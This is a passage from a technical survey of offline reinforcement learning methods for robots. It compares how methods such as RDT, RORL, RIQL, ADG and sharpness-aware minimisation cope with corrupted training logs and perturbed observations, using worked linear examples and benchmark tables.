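DT and RDT use the same transformer design, with three blocks and a history of 20 steps, so the history alone can't explain why RDT withstands perturbed observations better. RDT adds reward prediction, embedding dropout, error-based weights and data correction. Embedding dropout is the obvious candidate because it acts on the inputs, which is also where the perturbations occur. The weights and the correction deal with false labels in the log and don't operate after training.

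A simple linear case shows how dropout could help. Suppose the model predicts an action $a$ as a weighted sum of features, $\sum_j w_j h_j$. Dropout sets each feature to zero with probability $p$, and standard implementations divide the surviving ones by $1-p$ to keep the average unchanged. The expected squared error is then

$$\Big(a - \sum_j w_j h_j\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 h_j^2.$$

The second term penalises heavy reliance on any one feature. At $p = 0.1$, its coefficient is $1/9$. If four equal features carry the same information, spreading the weight evenly over them cuts the penalty to a quarter. If the errors in those features are independent, it also halves the typical error in the output.

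But if all four features come from the same joint sensor at the same time step, a false reading shifts them together, and spreading the weight across them doesn't help. Dropout should therefore help most when it pushes the model to combine different sensors or time steps. A transformer with 20 steps of history can do both, while a policy that sees only one time step can only combine sensors.

The experiments don't test this explanation. Xu and colleagues added RDT's protections to DT one at a time and, in other runs, removed them from RDT one at a time, but they don't describe either set of runs as using perturbed observations. Their comparison of embedding dropout with dropping raw states used accurate observations at deployment.

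The settings offer some indirect evidence, because RDT didn't use every protection at full strength in every run. For Adroit with false states, the dropout rate was 0.1 and data correction was off. The weighting was also nearly inactive, since with $\beta_a = 0.1$ an action label with an error of 0.5 still gets a weight of 0.975, and $\beta_r = 0$ gives every reward label full weight. In that run RDT was essentially DT with dropout and reward prediction, and it still came out ahead under perturbation, which fits the dropout explanation.

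Dropout does not explain another run well. The first version of the paper lists a dropout rate of zero for Kitchen with false rewards, yet Xu and colleagues reported that RDT kept its advantage there under perturbed observations. RDT started only slightly ahead, with an average score of 52.6 against DT's 49.3. If the perturbation runs used the listed settings, which seems likely, something other than dropout contributed to RDT's robustness.

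Reward prediction is the only addition that was fully active in both runs. This is a guess, but it might help by making the network extract more information about the robot's situation than copying actions requires. The label protections might also help indirectly. Suppose two almost identical logged states have very different actions because one was corrupted. A network that memorises both must change its output sharply between them, so a small error in a reading can produce the wrong action. Down-weighting or replacing the corrupted action removes the reason for that sharp change. This would matter most after training on noisy actions, the condition for which Xu and colleagues explicitly describe DT's drop.

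The case for dropout is even weaker for the walking robots, because in the first version the dropout rate chosen for their full logs was zero for every corrupted element. If dropout keeps RDT steady on the robotic hand, RDT with those settings would lack that protection on the walking robots, where RORL's resistance is best documented.

### Dropped frames and perturbed frames

An earlier transformer shows that training on damaged inputs can prepare a model for damaged inputs at deployment. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) presents DeFog, a version of DT for cases where some observations never arrive, for example because of a poor connection. During training, DeFog randomly hides observations and returns-to-go from the log and adjusts the share it hides. When a frame is missing, it repeats the last one received and adds an embedding of the number of consecutive frames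 lost. A final round of training updates only this embedding and the part of the network that predicts actions, to help DeFog cope with higher drop rates.

DeFog can use its memory when an observation is marked as missing, but perturbed observations carry no such mark. Corrupted states in a training log are also unmarked, and under random state corruption in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, DeFog averaged 33.9, compared with 46.0 for plain DT. With noisy actions, the two scored about the same, at 38.7 and 38.5. Training with hidden frames therefore seems to prepare a model poorly for incorrect ones. Xu and colleagues did not include DeFog in the combined test, so its resistance to perturbed observations is unknown.

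### Newer methods for corrupted data

The RDT paper appears to be the only one in this line of work with a combined test. Later methods have mostly been tested on corrupted training data. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) tests its Bayesian method, TRACER, against the standard random and adversarial attacks. Its hardest setting corrupts all four elements in turn, drawing a new share of the transitions for each. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* also uses corrupted training data, corrupting either the states alone or a mixture of states, actions and rewards.

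*ADG* uses a diffusion model to repair the log before another method learns from it. Its main experiments include the same small walking and Adroit logs as the RDT benchmark, and RIQL, DT and RDT are among the methods compared. Good results on those logs would not imply that the policy withstands perturbed observations. If the repair were perfect, the learner would produce the same policy as it does from clean data, with the same sensitivity to perturbation. The repair would also remove false states that might have helped the policy learn to handle perturbed observations.

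*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* comes closest to a test across both stages. It starts from IQL or RIQL policies trained on corrupted logs and continues training them online, where each trajectory has a set probability of corruption, separate from the log's corruption rate. But the agent keeps learning online, so it can adapt to the errors. A deployed policy under observation perturbation is fixed, so good scores after further training don't show how the original RIQL policy would have performed without it.

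## What mechanisms do the two kinds of robustness share?

Both kinds of robustness benefit when a policy or value function changes little between nearby states. Neighbouring time steps also help with both, because they can be used to estimate the robot's true state. Corrupted states in the training data make a simple policy less sensitive to changes in state, as a smoothing loss does. But they also bias the policy, and smoothing increases that bias.

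### One state, one slope

A simple example is a robot whose state $s$ is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, such as its forward tilt in standard deviations from the mean. The right action is always $a = 2s$, and the policy is a straight line, $\pi(s) = ws$, so training only has to find the slope $w$. Least squares on clean training data gives $w = 2$.

Now corrupt the log in the usual way, by adding noise drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$ to 30% of the states. This noise has a variance of $1/3$, so the noise variance over the whole log averages 0.1. The logged actions stay correct. Because the noise is independent of the state and averages to zero, the error that training minimises becomes

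$$\mathbb E\big[(2s - w\hat s)^2\big] = (2-w)^2 + 0.1\,w^2,$$

which is smallest at $w = 2/1.1 \approx 1.82$.

For this policy, training on a clean log with a smoothing loss is the same problem as training on a log with false states. If the penalty is the square of the largest change in action within a radius $\varepsilon$, it equals $\varepsilon^2 w^2$, or $0.1w^2$ at a radius of about 0.32. The total loss is again $(2-w)^2 + 0.1w^2$, and the slope is again 1.82.

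With both false states and smoothing, the penalties add up to $0.2w^2$ and the slope drops to $2/1.2 \approx 1.67$. Smoothing can't correct the bias from the false states because it also lowers the slope.

Statisticians call this bias regression dilution. Morgan, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Reflection on modern methods*, give the general formula for a single noisy input, in which the true slope shrinks by the factor

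$$\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2},$$

where $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the true values and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ that of the errors. To undo the bias, one multiplies the slope by the inverse, here 1.1. That requires knowing the size of the errors, which medical researchers estimate by measuring some of the patients twice.

When data is stored as trajectories, each state appears only once, so there are no repeat measurements to compare. The RIQL benchmark stores transitions as separate records, so most states appear twice, as the next state in one record and the current state in another. The two copies are corrupted independently. Comparing them could in principle reveal the errors, but none of RIQL's losses does this.

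### When the smaller slope is the right one

Whether 1.82 is a mistake depends on what the policy observes after training. The table gives the action's mean squared error for each of the three slopes when every observation has fresh random noise.

| Slope | Accurate observations | Radius 0.15 | Radius 0.5 | Noise variance 0.1, as in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.333 | 0.400 |
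| 1.82 | 0.033 | 0.058 | 0.309 | 0.364 |
| 1.67 | 0.111 | 0.132 | 0.343 | 0.389 |

If the deployed policy faces noise with the same variance as the noise in the log, 1.82 is the best slope for a linear policy, and correcting it would increase the error. At any other noise level, a different slope is best. At a perturbation radius of 0.15, a policy with a slope of 1.82 makes nearly twice the error of one with the true slope, and its error is smaller only at radii above 0.38. The doubly shrunken slope beats the true slope only at radii above 0.52, which is more than the largest radius in the combined test of Xu and colleagues.

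The protection against a deliberate attack is also small. An attacker who moves the reading by $\varepsilon$ moves the action by $w\varepsilon$, so lowering the slope $w$ from 2 to 1.82 reduces the damage by 9%.

(RORL smooths far less than this example does. Its policy-smoothing radius on walker2d-medium is 0.07, and a penalty of $0.07^2 w^2$ would lower the slope only to 1.99. RORL measures changes in the policy differently and weights the penalty, so this is just a rough comparison.)

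### More sensors and more flexible policies

A real robot has many sensors, and Morgan and colleagues point out that with several noisy inputs, some coefficients can grow rather than shrink. Suppose two sensors have a correlation of 0.9, the right action is twice the first reading, and the second is irrelevant. With independent noise of variance 0.1 on both, least squares changes the coefficients from 2 and 0 to 1.45 and 0.45. The policy now relies partly on the irrelevant sensor because it helps to average out the noise in the other.

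This makes the policy much steadier against random errors. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the variance they cause in the action depends on the sum of the squared coefficients, which falls from 4 to 2.3. An attacker who can push both readings in the worst direction is limited by the sum of the coefficients, which falls only from 2 to 1.9. So training on noisy states may help noticeably in a random-noise test but hardly at all against an adversary.

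For neural networks, Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the same correspondence holds when the noise is small. Adding noise of variance $v$ to the inputs during training leads to the same network as training on clean inputs with the loss

$$\mathbb E\big[(\pi(s)-a)^2\big] + v\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i \Big(\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s_i}\Big)^2\Big].$$

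The second term penalises steep responses. For a straight line it is exactly $vw^2$. Expanding the noisy loss for a curved function also produces a term with second derivatives, which can be negative and would make the loss unsuitable for training. Bishop showed that this term vanishes at the solution, to the same order of approximation, because the network's output there matches the average of the target actions and the errors multiplying the second derivatives cancel.

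The result does not transfer directly to a corrupted log. It assumes small noise, and a change of up to one standard deviation isn't small. Bishop's training method also draws new noise every time the network sees an example. The noise in a corrupted log is drawn only once, so over thousands of repetitions a flexible network can learn each false state as if it were real.

Fixed noise can make a policy rougher. Suppose the log records a state as 1.00 when its true value was 0.30, along with an action of 0.6 that was correct for the true state. The log also contains an accurate state of 1.05 with an action of 2.1. To fit both points, a network's output must rise by 1.5 over a distance of 0.05, a slope of 30. The effect is probably milder on Walker2d, because its states have 17 dimensions and most false states land far from any true one.

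RORL's smoothing loss meets Bishop's assumptions much better than false states in the log do, because it draws new perturbations at every update and keeps them small. It still differs in penalising the worst of the sampled perturbations instead of their average. False states in the log are therefore a poor substitute for a smoothing loss, even though the two are equivalent when the model is a straight line.

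### Smooth values and false next states

Smoothing looks more useful for corrupted data once one turns from the policy to the value function. In IQL and RIQL, a false next state enters the value target $r + \gamma V(s')$ through $V$. If $V$ changes by at most $L$ points per standard deviation of distance between two states, then

$$\big|\gamma V(\hat s') - \gamma V(s')\big| \;\le\; \gamma L\,\|\hat s' - s'\|.$$

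On Walker2d, random corruption at the standard scale typically moves a state by 2.4 standard deviations and never by more than 4.1. With $L = 5$, a false next state could therefore shift the target by at most about 20 points. False next states harm IQL mainly by producing occasional extreme targets, which a bound on $L$ would prevent. RIQL's Huber loss leaves the extreme targets in place but limits their influence on the fit.

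Bounded errors can still accumulate as they pass from one target to the one before. If a share $c$ of the next states is false, with an average displacement $d$, the error in the learned values can reach

$$\frac{c\,\gamma L d}{1-\gamma},$$

which is about $71L$ for the Walker2d figures. That would require all the errors to point in the same direction. Random ones partly cancel.

In RORL, a false next state changes both the state at which $Q$ is evaluated and the action that the policy proposes there, so bounding the error in the target requires a smooth policy as well as a smooth Q-function. The error is at most $\gamma(L_s + L_a L_\pi)\|\hat s' - s'\|$, where $L_s$ and $L_a$ limit how fast $Q$ changes with the state and the action, and $L_\pi$ limits how fast the policy's action changes with the state. RORL's two smoothing losses act on $L_s$ and $L_\pi$ but not on $L_a$.

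A bigger obstacle is that a false next state typically lies far outside the box within which RORL smooths its Q-functions. The Q-functions can therefore be nearly flat around both the true and the false state and still take very different values at each. A useful bound on that difference would have to hold over the whole distance between the two states, for instance through a limit on the weights of every layer. No experiment in this literature seems to have tested whether such a limit reduces the errors that corrupted data causes in the training targets.

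None of this applies to false rewards, which shift the target by their full error however smooth the value function is.

### Flat weights and gentle responses

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat minima in a network's weights $\theta$. At each update it first takes a step uphill on the loss $J$,

$$\theta' = \theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla J(\theta)}{\|\nabla J(\theta)\|},$$

then computes the gradient at $\theta'$ and uses it to update the original weights. The radius $\rho$ sets how far it looks.

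In the one-slope example, SAM doesn't change the learned slope. The loss on the corrupted log is a parabola with its minimum at 1.82, and its curvature is the same everywhere, so there is no flatter region for SAM to move toward. A smoothing loss would move the minimum to 1.67.

The two properties become linked when a network has more than one layer. Let $\pi(s) = w_2 w_1 s$, so that the slope is $w = w_1 w_2$. A small change in the weights moves the output by at most $|s|\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$ times the size of that change, and this factor can't be smaller than $|s|\sqrt{2|w|}$. So for states of ordinary size, flat weights limit the slope. But a small slope doesn't guarantee flat weights. Weights of 100 and 0.02 give the same slope of 2 as two weights of about 1.41, but they make the output 50 times as sensitive to changes in the weights.

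In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Le Xu and Jiayu Chen added SAM to IQL and RIQL. They corrupted 30% of the medium-replay logs for the three walking robots and trained each method three times. The scores below are averages over the robots.

| Corruption | IQL | IQL with SAM | RIQL | RIQL with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
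| States, random | 34.7 | 46.1 | 33.5 | 39.3 |
| Mixed, random | 34.2 | 42.7 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| States, adversarial | 31.1 | 43.8 | 43.2 | 50.4 |
| Mixed, adversarial | 13.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 29.7 |

SAM improved IQL in all twelve combinations of robot and corruption. The gain under adversarial mixed corruption comes almost entirely from Hopper, where the score rose from 16.3 to 55.3, with a standard deviation of 27.9 between runs. On the other two robots, the score rose by an average of 2 points. With SAM, RIQL's score fell in four of the twelve combinations, so the paper's statement that SAM consistently helps both methods is true only for IQL. Le Xu and Chen chose $\rho$ separately for each method, robot and type of attack, with values from 0.1 to 1, and left the original methods' settings unchanged.

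On HalfCheetah with randomly corrupted states, RIQL scored 26.0 without SAM. With SAM on the state-value function $V$ alone, it averaged 29.0 over four values of $\rho$, compared with 22.9 with SAM on the policy alone and 23.0 with SAM on the Q-functions alone. The main experiments therefore use SAM only for $V$.

This makes SAM a doubtful candidate for a shared defence. The robot doesn't use $V$ after training, so a flatter $V$ can make the policy steadier only indirectly, through the weights that set how strongly the policy imitates each logged action. The policy network receives the false readings at deployment, and applying SAM to it lowered the score even with accurate readings. Le Xu and Chen argue that sharp minima make a model sensitive to small changes in its inputs, but they did not perturb any observations at deployment.

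### A common scale

Normalisation sets the unit of distance for smoothing, corruption and perturbation. Suppose a robot's height has a standard deviation of 0.1 and one of its joint velocities has a standard deviation of 5, in raw units. Without normalisation, a smoothing radius of 0.1 would be a full standard deviation for height but only 2% of one for the velocity, so the smoothing would be severe for height and negligible for velocity. After normalisation, a radius of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation for both.

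Normalisation by itself improved RIQL's learning from corrupted data, but it is unclear whether it also makes a policy more robust to perturbed observations. Rescaling the inputs of a trained linear policy, and adjusting its coefficients to match, leaves every action unchanged. Any benefit would therefore have to come from normalisation changing what the policy learns, and RORL's ablations did not isolate this effect.

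### Restoring the log and restoring the reading

Denoising can remove the bias, which smoothing can't. If a denoiser eliminated three quarters of the noise variance in the one-slope example, the slope would rise from 1.82 to 1.95. The policy would also regain most of its sensitivity to false readings, so denoising the log does not replace a defence at deployment.

RDT's data correction does not change false states, but *ADG* addresses them with diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to predict noise added to examples in steps, and it normally needs those examples to be clean. When trained on a corrupted log, it begins to distinguish some of the false entries but soon fits them as if they were clean.

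ADG gets round this by adding so much noise that clean and corrupted entries look nearly alike. At diffusion step $k$, an entry $x$ becomes

$$x^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $k$ grows. If $x$ already contains noise of variance $1/3$, the total noise variance is $1-\bar\alpha_k+\bar\alpha_k/3$ instead of $1-\bar\alpha_k$. At $\bar\alpha_k = 0.5$ that is 0.67 compared with 0.50, which is easy to tell apart. At $\bar\alpha_k = 0.1$ it is 0.93 compared with 0.90.

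The first model, the detector, therefore trains only on steps 30 to 100 out of 100. It learns to recover the step-30 version of an entry from noisier versions, so its training never assumes that the logged entry is correct. A formula then converts its output into an estimate of all the noise in the entry, including any already in the logged data. ADG flags an entry when this estimate is large at step 30, where the added noise hides the least.

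A second diffusion model, the denoiser, trains only on the entries that passed. It then reconstructs the flagged ones, and any offline method can learn from the result. One model doing both jobs worked less well, apparently because the two training losses interfered with each other. (The supporting theory assumes Gaussian noise, while the main experiments use uniform noise and adversarial changes.)

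The tests cover twelve logs: the three walking robots' logs, both in full and cut to 10%, plus the small Kitchen and Adroit logs. In each pair of scores, the first is for random corruption and the second is for adversarial corruption. "All elements" means the state, action and reward of the same step are all corrupted.

| Method | False states | False states, after ADG | All elements | All elements, after ADG |
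|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 / 12.2 | 15.4 / 14.0 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 10.2 / 9.5 |
| IQL | 24.9 / 32.2 | 37.4 / 37.9 | 19.0 / 33.6 | 34.0 / 42.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 / 31.1 | 40.2 / 39.4 | 22.9 / 27.5 | 37.0 / 39.4 |
| DT | 45.0 / 46.2 | 58.3 / 60.4 | 32.7 / 47.8 | 41.0 / 54.1 |
| RDT | 51.9 / 51.3 | 57.8 / 57.6 | 51.8 / 41.7 | 55.7 / 49.3 |

When only the states are corrupted, DT does slightly better than RDT after the repair, so RDT's protections no longer seem to add anything. They still matter a lot when all elements contain random errors. In that case, DT scores 41.0 on the repaired logs, while RDT scores 51.8 without any repair. Repairing the logs helps RDT little in this case and lowers its score on six of the twelve.

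CQL's results may also help explain why RORL failed in the combined test. On the three Adroit logs with false states, CQL scores between −0.4 and 0.2 both before and after the repair. The same repair raises RIQL's scores under random corruption from 39.0 to 77.5 on the door task and from 5.2 to 27.8 on the object-moving task, so the repaired logs, though not clean, are evidently good enough to learn from. This supports the suspicion that methods which maximise a Q-function fail on these logs, corrupted or not, because the logs are small and narrow.

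Deleting the flagged entries is simpler than repairing them, but it did not reliably help IQL or RIQL. ADG's developers also tested perfect filtering, using the original data to remove every remaining false entry. IQL and RIQL were more robust with the repaired logs in that test, although the developers describe ADG as only competitive overall with perfect filtering for methods that learn from separate transitions. Sequence models fail when deletion leaves steps missing, because they need complete trajectories.

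ADG's counterpart at deployment is DMBP, a diffusion denoiser by Yang and Xu, who also helped develop ADG. ADG has to find the corrupted entries but can leave the other 70% unchanged, whereas DMBP has to correct every reading while the robot is moving. Repairing the full Walker2d log with ADG took 0.78 hours on one graphics card, less than the 1.27 hours needed to train RDT. ADG isn't used after the repair, so it adds no computation when the policy runs.

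Restoring a perturbed observation can also act as smoothing. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) trains game-playing agents that pass each observation through a diffusion model before acting. In its experiments, the distance between a true state and its perturbed version was smaller after both had passed through the model, at all three attack strengths. If the model halves this distance, the policy reacts half as strongly to a perturbation, even if the policy itself is no smoother. More diffusion steps take longer to run, which matters for a robot that has to act many times a second.

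### Using the steps before and after

These denoisers all need context, because it is rarely possible to tell from a single reading whether it is false. ADG uses a window of eleven steps, with five on either side of the entry it is checking. In tests on the full Walker2d log, detection and repair improved greatly as the window grew from one step to seven, then levelled off. IQL's score on the restored log followed the same pattern. DT's score depended less on the window, presumably because DT already uses the history itself.

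At deployment, the recurrent version of *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* uses a network to keep a running estimate of the true state from history. However, a deployed policy can't use later observations to detect errors, as is possible with a log. If a logged reading shows the walker nearly on the ground and the next shows it upright, the second reading exposes the error, but a robot has to choose its torques before that reading arrives.

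The two cases also differ in how accurate the context is. If 30% of the logged states are corrupted at random, at least one of a state's two immediate neighbours is accurate 91% of the time. A deployed policy with errors in every observation has no accurate neighbours to use, so it can only average the errors out.

Averaging only works on errors that differ from one reading to the next. Morgan and colleagues give an example from UK Biobank, a large health study that measured some participants again after about four years. For a single reading of systolic blood pressure, the factor needed to correct a diluted slope was 1.55 for the first reading of a visit and 1.62 for the second. With independent errors, averaging the two should have lowered it to about 1.29. It fell only to 1.50, because whatever made a patient's pressure unusual on that day affected both readings. (Some of the difference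 between visits may also be real change.)

If every tilt reading is 0.1 too high, the latest one is consistent with the history, and averaging cannot reveal the error. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* therefore estimates a sensor's offset separately and subtracts it before denoising. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by repeatedly pushing readings in one direction. The standard corruption of a log draws each error independently, so success in using history to repair a log is weak evidence that a method would withstand such an attack.

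## Where do the defences work against each other?

The defences conflict most directly when a training example has a large error. Adversarial smoothing searches for the nearby observation that most changes the network's output and trains on it, while a robust loss reduces the influence of large errors on the assumption that they come from corrupted data. The defences also use disagreement among Q-functions for different purposes and need different radii. A method could combine them, but simply adding their losses can undo part of the protection.

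### Opposite responses to a large error

RORL samples a few random readings around each logged state and smooths against the worst one. Yang and colleagues also tried averaging over all the samples. Compared with averaging, using only the worst made the policy more cautious under small perturbations and more robust under large ones. Drawing more samples also helped, but RORL did far better than SAC-10 even when it drew only one sample and so had no worst one to choose.

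RDT does the opposite with its labels. Its weight $\exp(-\beta_a e^2)$ shrinks quickly as the error $e$ grows. At a temperature $\beta_a$ of 1, an error of 1 gets a weight of 0.37 and an error of 3 gets 0.0001.

| Temperature | Error 0.3 | Error 1 | Error 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 0.07 | below $10^{-12}$ | practically 0 |

What counts as suspicious therefore depends heavily on the setting. In tests with noisy actions, Xu and colleagues found that low temperatures such as 0.1 worked better on Walker2d, while higher ones worked better on a kitchen task and the object-moving task.

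The weights discount entries with large errors, on the assumption that corrupted labels produce larger errors. In a run with corrupted actions, the weights kept DT from fitting the false labels and slightly lowered its error on the correct ones. Xu and colleagues also added the weights to behaviour cloning. Its average score rose from 6.3 to 12.2 with adversarial changes to the actions, but fell from 31.2 to 30.6 with adversarial changes to the states. When only the state is false, the action label is still correct, so a large error does not indicate a bad label. Discounting such an entry may even discard a useful example, because it pairs a false state with the right action.

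RDT's weight shrinks as the policy's error grows, so applying it to a loss computed at perturbed readings would reduce the influence of the worst readings. Suppose the error is 0.5 at the logged state and 1.5 at the worst reading nearby. At temperature 1, the gradient is 0.78 at the logged state but only 0.32 at the worst reading, which therefore has less than half the influence. The conflict is worse if the search for the worst reading maximises the weighted loss itself. The product $e^2\exp(-e^2)$ is largest at an error of 1, so the search would select a reading with an error of 1 over one with an error of 3.

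Computing the weight at the logged state and holding it fixed during the search avoids both problems. RORL's policy smoothing also avoids them, because it compares the policy's outputs at two readings and uses no action label.

A robust loss changes the relative weight of the smoothing term. RORL fits its Q-functions with a squared loss, which gives a false target that is 30 points off a gradient of 60 and an accurate one that is 0.5 off a gradient of 1. Under a Huber loss with a threshold of 1, these gradients fall to 1 and 0.5. With its coefficient unchanged, the smoothing term would then carry 60 times as much weight relative to the false target and twice as much relative to the accurate one. RORL multiplies its Q-smoothing loss by only 0.0001, so the ordinary fit dominates wherever the dataset supplies a target. Switching to a Huber loss would mean tuning that coefficient again.

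Rare rewards cause the same problem on clean data. In AntMaze, the reward appears only at the goal, so the Q-functions make a large error when they first train on it. Smoothing can spread the new value to nearby states, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this helps in such tasks. When they added smoothing to IQL, its average score over six clean AntMaze logs rose from 63.0 to 64.0. The score rose on the four logs from the smaller mazes but fell on the two from the largest maze, in one case from 47.5 to 40.0. A robust loss slows learning from the first reward because it caps the influence of large errors. RIQL beat IQL on corrupted AntMaze logs, so the cap evidently doesn't prevent learning. However, a loss that gave large errors almost no weight could keep the Q-functions from learning about the goal at all.

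### When 30% of actions are reversed

The one-slope robot from the state-noise calculation shows what happens when the labels are wrong instead. The right action is again $a = 2s$ and the policy $\pi(s) = ws$. This time the states are accurate, but 30% of the logged actions have the wrong sign. The mean squared error is

$$0.7\,(2-w)^2 + 0.3\,(2+w)^2,$$

which is smallest at $w = 0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.8$. Adding a smoothing penalty of $0.1w^2$ lowers the slope to $0.8/1.1 \approx 0.73$. Minimising the absolute error instead gives

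$$\mathbb E|s|\,\big(0.7\,|2-w| + 0.3\,|2+w|\big),$$

which is smallest at $w = 2$. The correct entries outnumber the false ones, and under this loss the size of an error doesn't increase its pull.

| Training loss | Slope | Change in action when the reading shifts by 0.1 | Error at a tilt of 1, accurate reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.80 | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| Squared error with smoothing | 0.73 | 0.07 | 1.27 |
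| Absolute error | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Absolute error with smoothing | 1.60 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

(The last row assumes that the tilt is normally distributed, as do the other results below that depend on its distribution.)

When the reading shifts by 0.1, the policy that recovered the right slope changes its action by 0.2, nearly three times as much as the smoothed policy does. The policy with the right slope is still usually better under attack. With a perturbation radius of $\varepsilon$, its action is wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$. The smoothed policy's action can be wrong by $1.27|s| + 0.73\varepsilon$, where $s$ is the true tilt and the first term is the error it makes even without an attack. The total is smaller than $2\varepsilon$ only when $|s| < \varepsilon$, which happens about 8% of the time at a radius of 0.1.

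RDT's weights also work in this example if training starts from a suitable slope. At temperature 1, training that starts from a slope of 0 settles at 1.99. If it starts from any slope below about $-0.5$, the correct entries have the larger errors, so the weights discount them and training settles at $-1.95$. Training with the absolute error doesn't get stuck this way, because an entry's pull on the slope stays constant however large its error is.

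The example shows that smoothing can't repair reversed labels and that repairing them can restore sensitivity to false readings. But robust losses do not always make policies more sensitive. If the corruption had tripled 30% of the actions instead of reversing them, least squares would give a slope of 3.2 and absolute error would still give 2, so the robust loss would both improve accuracy and reduce sensitivity. Symmetric noise, as in the standard random attack on actions, would leave the slope at 2 under either loss, so there would be no bias to remove.

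Reversal is also harsher than the standard adversarial attack on actions, which moves an action by at most one standard deviation, or 2 in this example. Reversing an action moves it by $4|s|$, which is more than 2 whenever the tilt is larger than 0.5. And the recovery depends on most labels being correct. If 60% of the actions were reversed, fitting with the absolute error would give a slope of $-2$.

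### One measure of disagreement, two uses

RORL and RIQL both apply a penalty when their Q-functions disagree. RORL uses it to penalise unfamiliar actions, while RIQL uses it to penalise logged entries that may be corrupted. The two penalties conflict when a logged entry is correct but rare.

Suppose a log contains a single record of a walker that stumbles and recovers with a long, quick step. The Q-functions give different values for the step because they have so little data. RORL would lower the values of untried actions near that state, which favours the recorded step, but RIQL would lower the value of the recorded step itself. With five Q-functions and $\alpha = 0.25$, a spread of 1 point lowers the value by about 0.5. With $\beta = 3$, the weight for copying the step then falls to $\exp(-1.5) \approx 0.22$ of what it was, though the learned state value falls too, which offsets part of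 this. A walker with perturbed observations will probably stumble more often, so it may need this record.

If the record is false, RIQL's response is the right one. RORL would hold down the alternatives to a step that never worked.

Yang and colleagues found that a larger ensemble or a lower quantile makes RIQL's penalty heavier. But the same settings make a policy more robust to one threat and less robust to another. RORL works well with a large ensemble and its lowest value, but RIQL doesn't use the lowest value because doing so can let false next states set off the downward spiral.

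The two uses could share one ensemble if each had its own quantile. With ten Q-functions, a combined method could use the lowest value for actions the policy proposes and the third-lowest, only about 0.66 standard deviations below the mean, for logged actions. The value target would still be a problem because it evaluates a proposed action in a logged next state that may be corrupted, so both reasons for caution apply.

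How the Q-functions get their targets also matters. In RORL's usual version, all ten train towards the same target, which removes some of their disagreement about a false next state. For AntMaze, Yang and colleagues gave each Q-function its own target, following earlier work that found independent targets crucial for estimating uncertainty. Independent targets should also help reveal false next states, because each Q-function would extrapolate differently from the impossible posture. They would not reveal false rewards, because every target includes the same false reward.

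Smoothing can weaken the signal that RIQL relies on. In the linear model that Yang and colleagues use to analyse RORL, every smoothing comparison counts as extra data and lowers the estimated uncertainty. In the simplest case, $m$ logged states with a smoothing radius of $\varepsilon$ add $m\varepsilon^2/3$ in each direction, whether the states are true or false. For the 302,000 transitions of the Walker2d medium-replay log and a radius of 0.03, this is equivalent to adding about 91 observations one standard deviation from the mean. However, the analysis gives the smoothing loss full weight. With the coefficient of 0.0001 used in the experiments, the figure drops to about 0.01 observations, so this conflict would matter only with much stronger smoothing.

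### Choosing a radius without clean data

Yang and colleagues chose RORL's three radii by search. For the attack experiments, they considered four values for each radius, or 64 combinations before counting the coefficients. The strength of the uncertainty penalty varied even more, with starting values on clean benchmark logs ranging from 0.1 for walker2d-medium to 5 for walker2d-random.

A researcher with a simulator can run each candidate policy and keep the best. Someone with only a corrupted log would have to hold back part of it for validation, and that part is corrupted too.

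| Policy | Slope | Squared error on the corrupted log | Absolute error on the corrupted log | Squared error on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.80 | 3.36 | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| Least squares with smoothing | 0.73 | 3.37 | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| Least absolute error | 2.00 | 4.80 | 0.96 | 0 |

The perfect policy ranks last by squared error on the corrupted log but first by absolute error, so a robust validation measure can help to choose between robust and ordinary losses. Neither measure favours smoothing, because the held-out log contains no deployment perturbations. If the log contained false states instead, validation would favour the slope that suits the noise in the log, whatever the noise at deployment.

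The radius therefore has to come from outside the log, such as from a sensor's specifications, which cover ordinary sensor errors but not attacks. A small radius is a cautious default. Yang and colleagues took their benchmark agents, trained with radii of 0.001 to 0.01, and tested them under attacks up to 0.05 on six logs. RORL held its performance within a certain range, while the scores of EDAC and SAC-10 fell faster in most of the tests. A small radius thus gives some protection against small errors without the loss of clean performance that seems to come with larger radii.

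RDT needs less tuning. Xu and colleagues chose its settings for each group of tasks rather than for each log, and used almost the same settings for adversarial corruption. The settings still depend on which element of the data is corrupted.

A combined method would also have to choose the radius and the weighting temperature together. In the one-slope example, a reading error of 0.1 moves the correct policy's action by 0.2. At temperature 1, an action error of that size gets a weight of 0.96, so the example keeps nearly all its influence. At temperature 30, the weight falls to 0.30, and ordinary sensor errors start to be discounted as corruption. Raising the temperature to catch false labels would therefore also discount the examples the policy needs to learn to stay steady under perturbation, at least if the loss used perturbed inputs.

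### Evidence from supervised learning

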